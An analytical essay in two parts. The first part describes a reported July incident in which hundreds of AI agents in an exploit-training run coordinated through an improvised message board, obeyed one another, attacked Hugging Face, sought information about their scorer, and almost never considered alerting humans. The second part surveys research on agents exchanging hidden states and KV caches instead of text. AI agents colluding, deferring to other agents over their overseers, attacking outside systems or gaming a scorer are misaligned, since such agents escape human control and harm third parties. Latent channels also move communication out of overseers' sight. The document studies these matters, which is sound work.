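Most likely, training and impossible tasks made the agents ready to collaborate, and the board let a single discovery redirect hundreds of them. That is considerable integration, since nobody could have predicted what most of the agents would do on 11 July without knowing what one of them had found. Abrahamsson and colleagues also found, in a small experiment that kept the model and tasks the same, that agents coordinated only when their stores were shared. A similar comparison with the main model from the July incident would be difficult because OpenAI has deactivated it and barred its own researchers from using it.

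### Did the board have authority over its members?

In *The Hermon Moment*, the philosopher Alexei Grinbaum (2026) argues that the agents did more than coordinate. He distinguishes the message board, which only stored messages, from "the Board", his name for the social entity the agents created by using it. Agents made rules and commitments through thousands of small exchanges. Later agents, and sometimes the same ones, then treated these as constraints on their own behaviour. Grinbaum calls this loop "self-transcendence".

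He gives four reasons for treating the Board as an entity in its own right:

- It was emergent, since nobody had set out to create it.
- It was persistent, since its projects and conventions continued when individual agents stopped running.
- It was one thing but internally differentiated, with owners, coordinators, recruiters and experimenters.
- It was normatively effective, which means that agents counted its demands as reasons for or against doing something.

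Grinbaum uses "authority" to mean the last of these. He is describing how the agents behaved and does not claim that they had a duty to obey. His main example is KAM1196A, an agent whose reasoning included the phrase "We should obey collective". Another agent could hold it to its promise. He also points out that some agents took their concerns to the board instead of to a human. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts and found only three to six agents that had considered alerting people, and none that tried.

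Authority of this kind does not depend on a leader. The founder's successor assigned many tasks, but it did not lead the attack on Hugging Face and lost interest when the attack produced nothing useful for its plans. Other agents took over as coordinators. Grinbaum concludes that different agents could fill the role of leader while the commitments and conventions continued.

The evidence for Grinbaum's fourth feature is weaker than for the other three. An agent that follows a tip because it expects to benefit is using information, not obeying an authority. By Wijk and colleagues' count, 97 of the 100 agents hoped to learn about the scorer, while 25 cited an assignment or division of labour. Obedience was also inconsistent. One agent noticed that many others were ignoring a HOLD and decided to respect it anyway, which suggests that the rule influenced that agent but not the others. Grinbaum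 acknowledges that nobody knows how representative the quoted exchanges are. And if OpenAI's training taught the model to take instructions from other agents, some of the Board's authority came from that training rather than from the agents' interactions.

Grinbaum also denies that the Board was a person. Its membership kept changing, its boundaries were porous, and it had no single procedure for making decisions and no institution through which anyone could hold it responsible. He compares it to a queue or a market, which people create by their own actions and which then constrains them without having a mind. He does not think that a group becomes responsible for its acts once it is complex enough. He thinks responsibility belongs to practices of judging and settling conflicts. He argues that the Board's practical authority, even in those matters, did not make it a person.

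Journalists used stronger language. Axios wrote in *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) that the agents had "built an organization" with a "sprawling hierarchy". Grinbaum quotes other reports of a "swarm", a "hierarchical quasi-government" and a "hive mind". He accepts that people need such a story, because nobody can read 70,000 raw messages and files. His title refers to an ancient Jewish text in which two hundred angels become a single band by swearing an oath on Mount Hermon. He expects people to tell the Board's history the same way, perhaps with the founder's request for help as the moment when the many agents became one, although the record contains no such moment.

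Of these descriptions, "hive mind" fits the evidence worst if it means that the agents thought as one. Each agent read the others' notes and then reasoned separately about what to do. The agents asked questions because they did not know what the others knew, and they signed messages because they could not otherwise be sure who had written what. A real beehive, which Queller and Strassmann count as an organism, is a better comparison because bees also coordinate without a common stream of thought. But worker bees share an evolutionary interest in their colony's success, whereas the agents mainly shared their training and a temporary problem.

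Grinbaum worries mainly that describing the attack as the work of a "rogue collective" shifts attention away from people. Readers may then ask less about those who designed, launched and supervised the agents. OpenAI's own report gives readers reason to ask about them. On 27 June, eleven days before the main board appeared, OpenAI staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run.

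## How do agents pass activations and caches to each other?

The agents in the July incident read one another's notes and then reasoned separately. A latent message replaces the note with numbers from inside the sender's computation.

Liu sorts eighteen works on latent communication by three questions: what the sender transmits, which layers of the two models correspond, and how the receiver merges the message with its own state. The main answers, from the least direct link to the most direct, are these:

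| What the sender transmits | Where it enters the receiver | How the receiver merges it |
|---|---|---|
| A blend of word embeddings | At the input, before the first layer | As if it were an ordinary word |
| The hidden state of one token | At a chosen layer | By combining it with its own hidden state |
| The last-layer hidden states behind a whole message | At the input | By inserting them into its prompt |
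| A KV cache from a different model | At a matching layer for each layer | Through a trained network that corrects its own cache |
| A KV cache from a copy of the same model | At the same layer, for every layer | By placing it in front of its own cache |

Messages further down the table are generally larger and require the two models to be more alike, but Liu notes that they aren't always more useful.

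### Embeddings and hidden states

Chau Pham and colleagues developed CIPHER in 2023 for debates between language models. Instead of drawing one token, a CIPHER agent sends the average of the embeddings of all the tokens in its vocabulary, weighted by their probabilities:

$$\bar{e} = \sum_{v} p(v)\, e(v)$$

In the earlier example, where "because" had a probability of 50 per cent and "again" 30 per cent, the message would be half the embedding of "because", plus three-tenths of the embedding of "again", plus small amounts of everything else. Du and colleagues credit CIPHER with preserving more of the sender's uncertainty and improving debates, but object that it conveys only the final probabilities and none of the computation behind them. The message also doesn't convey those probabilities exactly, because a vocabulary can have over 100,000 tokens and an embedding has only a few thousand numbers.

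Vignav Ramesh and Kenneth Li (2025) had one agent pass a hidden state to another. The receiver runs up to a chosen layer, combines the sender's hidden state with its own, for instance by adding the two, and then runs its remaining layers. This takes less computation than a text message because the sender doesn't have to write anything, and Du and colleagues report that it also raised accuracy. But it transfers only a single state once, so it can't easily convey several lines of thought, and someone has to find out which layer works best.

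Du and colleagues' own method, Interlat, sends a sequence of hidden states. While the sender writes a plan of $L$ tokens, the system saves the last-layer hidden state behind each one. It then inserts these states into the receiver's prompt, between two special markers $x_i$ and $x_j$:

$$E = [e(x_1), \dots, e(x_i),\; h_1, h_2, \dots, h_L,\; e(x_j)]$$

The receiver's first layer normally takes embeddings, which are quite different from last-layer hidden states, so a small trained adapter rescales the hidden states first. Du and colleagues also trained the receiver to choose the right next action, to change its predictions when it gets a message from the wrong task, and to keep its predictions close to those it would make from the written plan. Without the third goal, the receiver could meet the second by predicting odd tokens.

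Du and colleagues tested Interlat on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. A receiver based on Qwen2.5-7B completed 70.5 per cent of tasks in familiar settings and 65.4 per cent in unfamiliar ones. When it received the same plans as text, it completed 64.3 and 62.4 per cent, but it had been trained to use latent messages. A model they trained on written plans instead reached 67.1 and 64.9 per cent, which cuts Interlat's lead in unfamiliar settings to half a point, less than one task in a test set of 134. Interlat's lead over the model trained on written plans was larger at 0.5 billion parameters (57.5 against 50.8 per cent).

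Interlat's messages can also be much shorter than the plans they convey. Du and colleagues trained the sender to feed each last hidden state back in as its next input, without generating text in between. This compressed messages to as few as eight hidden states, with performance that they describe as competitive, and made communication up to 24 times as fast.

### Translating one model's cache for another

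An agent that receives embeddings or hidden states at its input still has to run them through all its layers. Receiving a KV cache instead avoids that work, but different models store different numbers for the same text, so one model cannot use another's cache without translating it.

Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, trained a network called a fuser to translate one model's cache for another. They first checked whether the cache entries for a text can hold information from outside that text. A model scored 58.4 per cent when it read each question alone and 63.4 per cent when it read some solved examples first. When they deleted the examples' cache entries after the model had read the question, it still scored 62.3 per cent. The entries for the question therefore held most of the benefit of the examples, even though the question's wording was the same.

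The full procedure has five steps:

1. Both models read the same question, and each fills its own cache.
2. The system matches their tokens, since the two tokenizers may split the text differently. If the receiver has one token for "logins" and the sender has "login" and "s", the system uses the longer piece, "login".
3. It matches their layers from the end, pairing the last with the last. Qwen3-0.6B has 28 layers and Qwen2.5-0.5B has 24, so the first four layers of a Qwen3-0.6B receiver get nothing from such a sender.
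4. For each matched layer $n$ of the receiver, the fuser $\mathcal{F}_n$ computes a correction from both caches and adds it to the receiver's own cache $C_n$.
5. The receiver writes its answer from the corrected cache. The sender writes nothing.

The fourth step, with $\mathcal{G}(n)$ for the sender's matching layer and $C^{S}$ for its cache, is

$$C^{\text{fused}}_n = C_n + \mathcal{F}_n\left(C_n,\, C^{S}_{\mathcal{G}(n)}\right)$$

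Inside the fuser, a learned projection joins both caches and converts them into a correction in the receiver's format. A second part scales the correction according to the input, and a gate at each layer either adds it or blocks it. The fuser learns from 500,000 examples to make the receiver more likely to give the right response, while both language models stay unchanged.

Adding the translated cache to the receiver's own cache works much better than replacing the receiver's cache with it. When Fu and colleagues replaced the cache, average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests was 20.7 per cent, lower than guessing among four options would give. Adding the translated cache instead raised accuracy to 44.9 per cent, and including the gates raised it to 48.0 per cent.

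With Qwen3-0.6B as the receiver, their results average out as follows:

| Setup | Average accuracy on the four tests |
|---|---|
| Receiver alone | 37.0% |
| Receiver trained on the same data, with no sender | 41.5% |
| Text hint from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 42.6% |
| Fuser, with a copy of the receiver as sender | 46.4% |
| Fuser, with Qwen2.5-0.5B as sender | 48.0% |

The cache link was also about 3.5 times as fast as text with this sender. Across three senders, it scored 3.1 to 5.4 points higher than text on average.

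In the fourth row, the sender is a copy of the receiver that reads the same question. It produces the same cache, so its message contains nothing that the receiver doesn't already have. Yet this setup achieves about 9.5 of the 11 points that the fuser adds to the receiver's score. Most of the gain must therefore come from the fuser's training and extra computation, and only the last 1.5 points depend on receiving a different model's cache.

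A stronger sender clearly contributes something. With Qwen3-4B as the sender and a more elaborate fuser, the small receiver closed 76 to 86 per cent of the gap between its own scores and the larger model's when it received the cache, compared with 14 to 24 per cent when it received text. But the text sender was instructed to give the essential background knowledge in one clear sentence and not to answer the question. The cache had no such restriction, so it could carry the larger model's preferred answer. A text sender that could also state its answer would have been a stronger baseline.

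### Joining the caches of two copies

If every agent runs on the same model, they can share activations and caches without translating them. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) uses this in LatentMAS, a system that requires no training. In its simplest form, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work one after another, and only the solver writes text.

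The other three think in latent steps. A latent step draws no token and converts the last hidden state $h_t$ straight into the next input:

$$e_{t+1} = h_t W_a, \qquad W_a \approx W_{\text{out}}^{+} W_{\text{in}}$$

Here $W_{\text{in}}$ is the table of embeddings and $W_{\text{out}}$ is the matrix that turns the final hidden state into a score for every token. The symbol $^{+}$ stands for the pseudo-inverse, the closest substitute for an inverse when a matrix is not square. Zou and colleagues choose $W_a$ to bring $W_{\text{out}} W_a$ as close as possible to $W_{\text{in}}$. With $U$ as shorthand for $W_{\text{out}}$, this means solving one linear equation (up to a scaling factor):

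$$(U^{\top} U + \lambda I)\, W_a = U^{\top} W_{\text{in}}$$

The small number $\lambda$ keeps the calculation stable. The result should resemble a single token's embedding if the hidden state points clearly to that token, or a mixture of embeddings if it is divided between several, somewhat like a CIPHER message that an agent sends to itself. The system calculates $W_a$ once and reuses it at every step. On three tests, this conversion raised accuracy by 2.3 to 5.3 per cent compared with feeding back the raw hidden states.

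Suppose the testing and repairing agents from the earlier examples run on two copies of Qwen3-4B. One relay between them would go like this:

1. The testing agent reads its instructions and the test log, 1,000 tokens in all. This prefill gives it 1,000 cache entries in each of the model's 36 layers.
2. It takes 40 latent steps. Each adds one more entry to every layer, and no words appear.
3. The system copies the whole cache, now 1,040 entries per layer, or about 150 megabytes.
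4. At every layer $l$, it places the testing agent's keys and values in front of the repairing agent's:

$$K_{B}^{(l)} \leftarrow \left[K_{A}^{(l)};\, K_{B}^{(l)}\right], \qquad V_{B}^{(l)} \leftarrow \left[V_{A}^{(l)};\, V_{B}^{(l)}\right]$$

5. The repairing agent reads its own instructions of 200 tokens. At each layer, the queries from these tokens can match any of the testing agent's 1,040 keys, and a good match draws in the corresponding value.
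6. It writes its answer one token at a time, perhaps "Reject the form if the password field is empty." While it writes, it can attend to the log, to the 40 latent steps and to its own instructions.

The attention calculation treats all these entries alike, so the repairing agent could tell which agent produced an entry only from its content or position. Of the channels described so far, this is the closest to a gap junction, where a signal arrives with nothing to show which cell sent it.

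With more agents in the line, the cache grows. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) writes the memory that agent $i$ passes on as

$$\mathcal{M}_i = \mathcal{M}_{i-1} \oplus \mathcal{M}_{i,\text{prefill}} \oplus \mathcal{M}_{i,\text{reasoning}}$$

where $\oplus$ joins the caches end to end. By the time the solver starts, its cache contains the prompts and latent steps of the planner, the critic and the refiner.

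Zou and colleagues call this transfer "lossless" and prove that an agent which loads the cache computes the same output as one that processes the sender's inputs again. The proof covers only the copying, not the quality of the reasoning in the latent steps. Zou and colleagues also calculate that a latent step in Qwen3-4B can be 236 times as efficient as a text token. This figure assumes that a hidden state combines as many independent features as it has numbers, and that each feature is present, absent or reversed. It therefore measures a latent step's capacity, which can be far more than the information it contains.

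### Is LatentMAS more accurate or just faster?

Zou and colleagues compared LatentMAS with a single agent and with the same four agents exchanging text. These are some of their results for Qwen3-8B, with the number of tokens written and the time per run:

| Test | Single agent | Four agents, text | Four agents, latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exams) | 53.0%; 2,098 tokens; 476 s | 75.0%; 4,260 tokens; 1,923 s | 75.3%; 1,555 tokens; 928 s |
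| MBPP+ (programming) | 64.8%; 2,053 tokens; 1,064 s | 69.5%; 3,695 tokens; 3,628 s | 74.6%; 1,164 tokens; 1,275 s |
| GPQA-Diamond (hard science) | 39.9%; 6,435 tokens; 813 s | 43.4%; 17,986 tokens; 5,771 s | 45.5%; 4,571 tokens; 854 s |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 50.0%; 12,891 tokens; 421 s | 53.3%; 38,596 tokens; 2,808 s | 56.7%; 8,953 tokens; 688 s |

LatentMAS was consistently faster than the text team. Over all the tests, it ran about four times as fast and wrote 71 per cent fewer tokens. In a second arrangement, where specialists in mathematics, science and code report to a summariser, it wrote 84 per cent fewer tokens. A single agent was somewhat faster than LatentMAS in all four rows of the table, but less accurate.

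The gains in accuracy over text are small. Zou and colleagues report average gains of 2.8 per cent for the line of agents and 4.6 per cent for the specialists, but the individual scores in their tables for three Qwen3 models give much smaller average gains, about 1.5 and 0.8 percentage points. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so a lead of 3.4 points on it means one more problem solved.

It is not clear that the latent link caused those gains. In a further experiment with Qwen3-8B, agents reasoned in text but passed on their caches. They scored 90.1 per cent on GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems), 68.0 on MBPP+ and 71.2 on MedQA, compared with 92.3, 69.5 and 75.0 for the team that used text for everything. Changing only the link therefore made the team slightly worse, and it outperformed the text team only when its members also reasoned in latent steps. Zou and colleagues also tried latent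 reasoning with text messages, which scored even lower on all three tests. But this was hardly a fair test of text, because the messages contained only the last 128 tokens that the sender wrote.

### Why positions have to be adjusted

The relay also depends on how the system numbers the tokens. Attention by itself ignores word order, so many models, including Qwen's, use a method known as rotary position embedding. It treats the numbers in each key and query as pairs and rotates every pair by an angle that grows with the token's position. Suppose the angle is 10 degrees per position. The model rotates a key at position 3 by 30 degrees and a query at position 5 by 50. The score between them depends on the difference of 20 degrees, which corresponds to a distance of two positions. In general, if $R_m$ is the rotation for position $m$,

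$$(R_m q)^{\top} (R_n k) = q^{\top} R_{n-m}\, k$$

A cached key therefore includes its token's original position. If the repairing agent restarted the numbering for its own instructions, its fifth token would appear to have the same position as the fifth token of the testing agent's prompt. With one sender, the receiver can avoid this by putting the sender's cache first and continuing the count, here from 1,041.

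With two senders, both caches start at position 1, so the system has to move one of them. It can do this without running the model again, by giving each key the missing part of the rotation. To move a key from position $n$ to position $n'$, it computes

$$k' = R_{n'-n}\, k$$

Values contain no rotation and stay as they are. Liu lists mismatched positions as a recurring failure in latent systems.

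Even with correct positions, the joined cache differs from one that a single agent would have built from both texts, because the second sender computed its entries without seeing the first sender's text. The receiver has to connect the two texts when it answers.

### Several senders and a different receiver

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *See What I See, Know What I Think*, put translation and joining together in a method they call dense latent communication. It converts a sender's cache in four steps:

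1. Remove the sender's rotations from the keys.
2. Match layers by relative depth. If the sender has $L_S$ layers and the receiver $L_R$, the receiver's layer $l$ takes the sender's layer

$$a(l) = \min\left(\text{round}\left(\frac{l\, L_S}{L_R}\right),\, L_S - 1\right)$$

   With 40 layers in the sender and 36 in the receiver, for example, layer 18 takes layer 20.

3. Pass every key and value through a small trained network. Each group of attention heads in each layer has its own networks, and a learned weight between 0 and 1 sets how strongly the result counts.
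4. Rotate the translated keys for their new positions in the receiver. If there are several senders, join their caches end to end first.

Chen and colleagues train these networks in two phases. In the first, both models read the same text, and the networks learn to turn the sender's cache into the one that the receiver built itself. This prepares the receiver to work without a cache of its own. In the second, the networks learn to make the receiver answer correctly. *Cache-to-Cache* uses only the second kind of training, and its fuser corrects a cache that the receiver already has.

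This made a large difference when the receiver could not see the question. With Qwen3-8B as sender and Qwen3-4B as receiver, translated caches let the receiver solve 91.4 per cent of GSM8K and 81.6 per cent of MATH-500, a harder set of mathematics problems. No pair of Qwen3 models got above 3.0 per cent on MATH-500 with the *Cache-to-Cache* method. With written messages, receivers solved only 19 to 57 per cent of GSM8K, but this is weak evidence about text as a channel because the sender could have copied the question into its message word for word.

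When both agents could read the question, translated caches beat text for all six pairs of Qwen3 models on the three kinds of test that the networks had trained on. The lead on MATH-500 ranged from 6 to 22 points. On three tests from outside the training data, caches won on one for every pair, but text won on general knowledge and on five of the six medical comparisons.

### What does a doubled score on HotpotQA mean?

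Translated caches also had a large lead over text on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require facts from two documents. Chen and colleagues gave each of two Qwen3-8B senders one of the relevant documents along with some irrelevant ones. Neither knew what the question would be. The receiver, Qwen3-4B, then got the question and the remaining irrelevant documents. Over 7,241 questions, it scored as follows:

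| How the receiver got the senders' documents | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| As translated caches | 55.97% | 70.15% |
| As text, in one prompt with everything else | 35.88% | 47.32% |
| As text, forwarded with each sender's label | 23.84% | 30.45% |

Exact match counts an answer as correct only if it has the same words as the official one, while F1 gives partial credit for shared words.

The senders forwarded their documents in full, so the receiver had every fact it needed in both text conditions. The usual argument for latent messages is that writing discards most of the information a model holds. That can explain this gap only if the sender's cache contains useful results from processing the documents that are not in the text.

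It might, because the larger model may have recognised connections that the smaller one would miss. Chen and colleagues suggest that the way evidence is represented and integrated matters, as well as its availability.

Training is a simpler explanation. Chen and colleagues trained the translating networks for this task but did not train the receiver on either text condition. At 128 numbers per key, the networks have about 300 million trained parameters for a receiver of this size, so they could have learned both how to translate a cache and what HotpotQA answers look like. An untrained model that replies "The city is Paris" when the official answer is "Paris" gets no credit for an exact match and only partial credit on F1.

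The two text conditions differ mainly in labels and layout, yet their exact-match scores are 12 points apart, which suggests that these details matter a lot. In *Cache-to-Cache*, a trained fuser produced most of its benefit even when the message contained nothing new, which is another reason for caution.

Two further experiments would help to separate these explanations. One would train the receiver on the same HotpotQA examples with the documents as text. If it then scored about 56 per cent, the caches would have added nothing beyond training. The other would use Qwen3-4B as its own sender, to show how much the score depends on a larger model processing the documents. Neither would show how much of the message's content the receiver uses, which requires altering the message itself.

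### What the link requires

A latent link reads numbers out of one model mid-computation and inserts them into another. Someone who can only send text to a model on a company's servers cannot do this. Liu therefore counts the release of open-weight models among the developments that made the field practical. The main experiments described here all used such models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

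The models also have to match, or somebody has to train a translator. LatentMAS requires all agents to have layers of the same shape. Matching shapes may not be enough, because further training can change what a model's internal numbers represent without changing their layout. Each translator works from one sender to one receiver, so connecting ten different models in every direction would take 90 of them. Chen and colleagues got a translator to work from Mistral-7B to Qwen3-4B, which come from different companies. However, when the receiver could not see the question, the translator beat text only on the kinds of test used in training.

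Size is the third constraint. Liu gives a condition for when sending a latent message saves time:

$$t_{\text{saved}} > t_{\text{setup}} + \frac{S}{B} + t_{\text{align}} + t_{\text{inject}}$$

The left side is the time that the agents save by not writing and rereading text. The right side contains the time to set up the transfer, the message size $S$ divided by the connection speed $B$, and the times to translate the message and insert it. Sending the 557-megabyte cache from the first section would take about 4.5 seconds over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the receiver could process the same 3,800 tokens in half a second, sending the text would be faster.

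On a single chip, sharing caches can be faster than sending text. Fu and colleagues ran both of their models on one graphics processor, where fusing the caches took 90 milliseconds and writing an 80-token message took 1,312 milliseconds. Their speed gains, like most in this field, therefore apply to agents that run on the same hardware.

Smaller messages may sometimes be enough. Chen and colleagues had Qwen3-4B send caches to a copy of itself and blanked out most of the contents. When the receiver could also read the question, its scores on three tests fell by at most about three points with only 10 of the 288 groups of keys and values kept. The receiver needed more than half of the groups when it couldn't read the question.

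### Is anyone using latent messages in products?

The results above all come from benchmark experiments rather than products. Du and colleagues describe Interlat as a feasibility study. Chen and colleagues note that they tested no more than three agents at a time and few pairs of models from different families.

Serving software such as vLLM, which Zou and colleagues used for some of their tests, can store the cache for an opening passage that many requests share, so that the model doesn't have to process the passage again. Liu separates this kind of reuse from latent messages because its purpose is to avoid repeating a computation, not to tell another agent something. A product that reuses caches this way is not evidence that its agents communicate through them.

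These papers do not show whether any company already uses latent messages between agents. A company that has the weights of its models and runs them on its own servers meets the main technical requirements. Its users might not notice, because in a system like LatentMAS the last agent still answers in ordinary text.

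## How much of a latent message does the receiver use?

Liu argues for latent messages partly on the grounds that a hidden state has far more capacity than a token. With a vocabulary of 150,000, a token carries at most $\log_2 150{,}000 \approx 17.2$ bits, while a hidden state of 4,096 16-bit numbers occupies 65,536 bits, about 3,800 times as much.

But 17 bits is a limit on information, while 65,536 bits is only an amount of storage. A photograph of a printed page takes up far more storage than a text file of the page, even though both contain the same words.

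### Storage is not information

A second copy of a model can rebuild a cache from its text. In the notation of information theory,

$$H(C \mid X, W) = 0$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty about the cache $C$ that remains for someone who already has the text $X$ and the weights $W$. However many megabytes the cache takes up, it gives such a receiver no information beyond the text.

The latent steps in LatentMAS are also deterministic, because the agent samples no tokens during them. A copy of the model with the same prompt could reproduce every step, apart from rounding errors.

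A message can be useful without containing new information. For example, a receiver that already has two long numbers could work out their product, but being sent the product saves it the multiplication. A sender may also have documents that the receiver lacks, or run a different model that knows more. Changing the message and checking the receiver's answers can show whether any of this helps the receiver, which counting bits can't.

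### Swapping one message for another

Zhang and Emu did this in July 2026 with LatentMAS, using Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. They kept the final agent's own prompt and settings fixed and gave it one of four things:

- the message that the earlier agents had produced for the question;
- no message;
- a message that the same agents had produced for a different question, of roughly the same length;
- a message that the final agent had produced for itself, with the same amount of computation.

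The first three split the effect of a message into two parts. If $U$ is accuracy, then

$$U_{\text{right}} - U_{\text{none}} = (U_{\text{other}} - U_{\text{none}}) + (U_{\text{right}} - U_{\text{other}})$$

The first bracket is the effect of getting a message about the wrong question. The second is the value of content that belongs to the right one. Zhang and Emu's results, in percentage points, were as follows (ARC-Challenge is a set of multiple-choice science questions):

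| Test and model | Questions (runs in total) | Total effect | Effect of another question's message | Value of the right content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 100 (300) | -1.00 | -6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | 60 (120) | +1.67 | +3.96 | -2.29 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 60 (60) | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 40 (40) | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-4B | 80 (160) | -0.63 | -2.97 | +2.34 |
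| ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-8B | 40 (80) | 0.00 | -1.56 | +1.56 |

On GSM8K, having a message hurt Qwen3-4B's performance, while having the right content helped. The 95 per cent intervals for both effects exclude zero, but the effects nearly cancelled, so the channel made almost no difference overall. With Qwen3-8B, the estimates have the opposite signs.

On MATH-500, more than half of Qwen3-4B's 15-point gain remained when the message was about a different problem. The experiment doesn't show why such a message helps, though it may lead the receiver to reason more productively. The right content accounted for 6.67 points of the gain, or four problems out of 60, and its interval of 0.42 to 12.50 points only just excludes zero. The corresponding interval for Qwen3-8B includes zero, as do those for ARC-Challenge.

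The self-made message tests whether a separate sender adds anything. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B scored 2.00 points lower with the sender's message than with its own, but the interval includes zero. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B scored 10.00 points higher with the sender's message than with its own (interval 2.50 to 20.00). That difference equals the total effect in the table, so the receiver's own message about the right problem added nothing, while a sender's message about the wrong problem added 8.13 points. With 40 problems and one run of each, this odd result could easily be chance.

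### A larger test of the same system

Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, repeated the central comparison with 500 questions and five runs of each. They shuffled the caches within each batch so that every question got a cache made for a different question. Both conditions therefore used the same set of caches and differed only in which question each cache was paired with.

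Qwen3-8B solved 93.68 per cent of GSM8K problems whether it received the right caches or the wrong ones. Across seven combinations of model size and test, Cheng and colleagues ruled out a difference of more than 2.8 points in either direction. They chose that margin because it is the average gain over text that Zou and colleagues claim for LatentMAS. The largest difference they found was 1.52 points, for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K. It is in the same direction as Zhang and Emu's 5.17-point difference but less than a third as large, and it is based on far more data.

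They found no advantage for the right cache with Mistral-Nemo-12B either, but could not rule out a difference of 2.8 points. Their GSM8K and ARC-Challenge questions came from the public training sets, which the models may have memorised. If so, the receiver would have needed even less help than usual.

Filling the cache with zeros lowered Qwen3-8B's score on the medical test MedQA by 14.7 points, but substituting another question's cache lowered it by only 0.4. The receiver seems to have relied on having a normal cache in that position, whatever question the cache came from. Comparing the real cache only with a blank one would have made the receiver appear to rely heavily on the message.

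*On the Role of Learned Alignment Matrices in LatentMAS*, an abstract from a 2026 machine-learning conference, reports a similar result from a different experiment. Removing the transfer between agents entirely gave similar or better scores in mathematics and science, but in programming, latent collaboration beat a single agent.

### Trained links can help without the message

Fu and colleagues' trained fuser improved the receiver even when the sender had nothing to add. *Draft-KV* (Wu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) shuffled the released fuser's messages between questions to measure how much of its gain depended on the message, using Qwen2.5-0.5B as the sender and Qwen3-0.6B as the receiver.

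| Test | Gain over the receiver alone | Part of the gain that required the right message |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 12.29 points | -0.47 points |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 13.40 points | 0.00 points |
| ARC-Challenge | 15.44 points | 0.42 points |

Wu and colleagues call this the "information-use gap". When they trained four fusers of their own, the effect of shuffling was indistinguishable from zero in 13 of 20 comparisons and small in the rest.

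If the receiver hardly uses the message, a better sender shouldn't help much. The strongest sender scored 29.85 points higher than the weakest on MMLU-Redux, but replacing the weakest with the strongest raised the receiver's accuracy by only 3.54 points.

### Deleting most of the cache

Engineers should also be able to shrink a message that receivers barely use. Li, An and Du (2026), in *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay*, tried this with LatentMAS on Qwen3-4B. Each agent passed on all its latent steps but only part of the cache for its prompt. The method works like this:

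1. Add up the attention that each prompt token gets from the agent's latent steps, and keep the entries with the highest totals.
2. Take the values of the discarded entries, $V_{\text{del}}$, and remove everything that a combination of the kept values could already express. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular directions that span the kept values, the remainder is

$$R = V_{\text{del}} - V_{\text{del}}\, Q Q^{\top}$$

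3. Average this remainder, giving more weight to tokens that got more attention, and reduce it to its few main directions.
4. Add the result to every kept value, scaled up if the discarded tokens had received a lot of attention.

This left between 9.9 and 20.2 per cent of the prompt cache. Li, An and Du also tried passing on only the latent steps and a few opening tokens that keep attention stable.

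| Test | Full cache | 10–20% of the prompt cache | Latent steps only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 89.0% | 87.5% | 82.2% |
| GPQA | 39.3% | 34.0% | 29.8% |
| MedQA | 61.7% | 61.4% | 57.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | 87.0% | 85.8% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 48.9% | 52.2% | 53.3% |
| MBPP+ | 58.2% | 59.7% | 61.7% |

A latent message a fraction of the full size can work about as well as the full one, and sometimes better. Li, An and Du suggest that the next agent needs the prompt as evidence on knowledge tests, whereas in programming the prompt is more like a scratchpad whose clutter can distract the agent.

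The part of this explanation about knowledge is doubtful. Every agent in LatentMAS has the question in its own prompt, so deleting the sender's copy doesn't deprive the receiver of any facts. Cheng and colleagues found that using a cache from a different question caused almost no loss on GSM8K, ARC-Challenge and MedQA. The drops in those rows may come from disturbing the cache's usual form rather than from losing its content.

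The prompts may also explain why a wrong message does so little harm. LatentMAS warns its final agent that the latent information might be irrelevant and instructs it to ignore anything unhelpful. This would not explain why the receiver gained so little from correct messages.

### Why the point of entry matters

A receiver may also fail to use a message because the message enters its computation in the wrong place. Deng, Liu and Zhu tested this in *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (October 2026) with two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B. The sender read a short passage containing the answer to a question, and the receiver read the same passage with the answer blanked out. The researchers then shared either the sender's cache or its hidden states with the receiver, and either replaced the receiver's own or added to them.

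| What they shared | In place of the receiver's own | Alongside the receiver's own |
|---|---|---|
| KV cache (200 questions) | 0 to 20% | 55.5%, or 69.5% with a small trained adapter |
| Hidden states (the 89 questions that the receiver could answer from the full passage) | 74.2% | 43.8% |

In the cache tests, the receiver scored 18 per cent with no useful message and 66.5 per cent when it read the full passage itself. None of the eight ways of replacing the keys clearly beat 18 per cent. One of them, which swapped each key for the most similar key the receiver had produced in other texts, reduced accuracy to zero.

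Deng and colleagues attribute the failure to how attention works. Keys compete for a query's attention, so a tiny change in a key can shift attention to the wrong token. Adding a second cache leaves the receiver's own keys intact. Hidden states enter before this step, and later layers tolerate small errors in them much better. The rule also fits Fu and colleagues' result that replacing a receiver's cache was worse than guessing, while correcting it helped.

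Replacing hidden states closed about two-thirds of the gap between giving the receiver no useful message and giving it the full passage. Over all 120 questions in the experiment, the receiver scored 20 per cent with no useful message, 56.7 per cent with replacement and 74.2 per cent with the full passage. Deng and colleagues say that replacement reaches the receiver's normal performance, because their table also gives replacement a score of 74.2 per cent. But that score covers only the 89 questions the receiver had got right with the full passage. The experimenters also supplied the exact positions and the layer at which to insert the hidden states, which a working system would have to find.

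A model can fail to use caches even from closely related models. Deng and colleagues trained one adapter on the receiver's own caches, then gave it caches from three further-trained versions of the same model. In this test, four senders shared their caches, and only one had the answer in its input.

| Sender | Similarity to the receiver's cache (1 = identical) | Gain over the strongest control |
|---|---|---|
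| The receiver's own model | 1 | 31.0 points |
| Version trained to follow instructions | 0.9994 | 32.5 points |
| Version trained on code | 0.9933 | 3.0 points (interval includes zero) |
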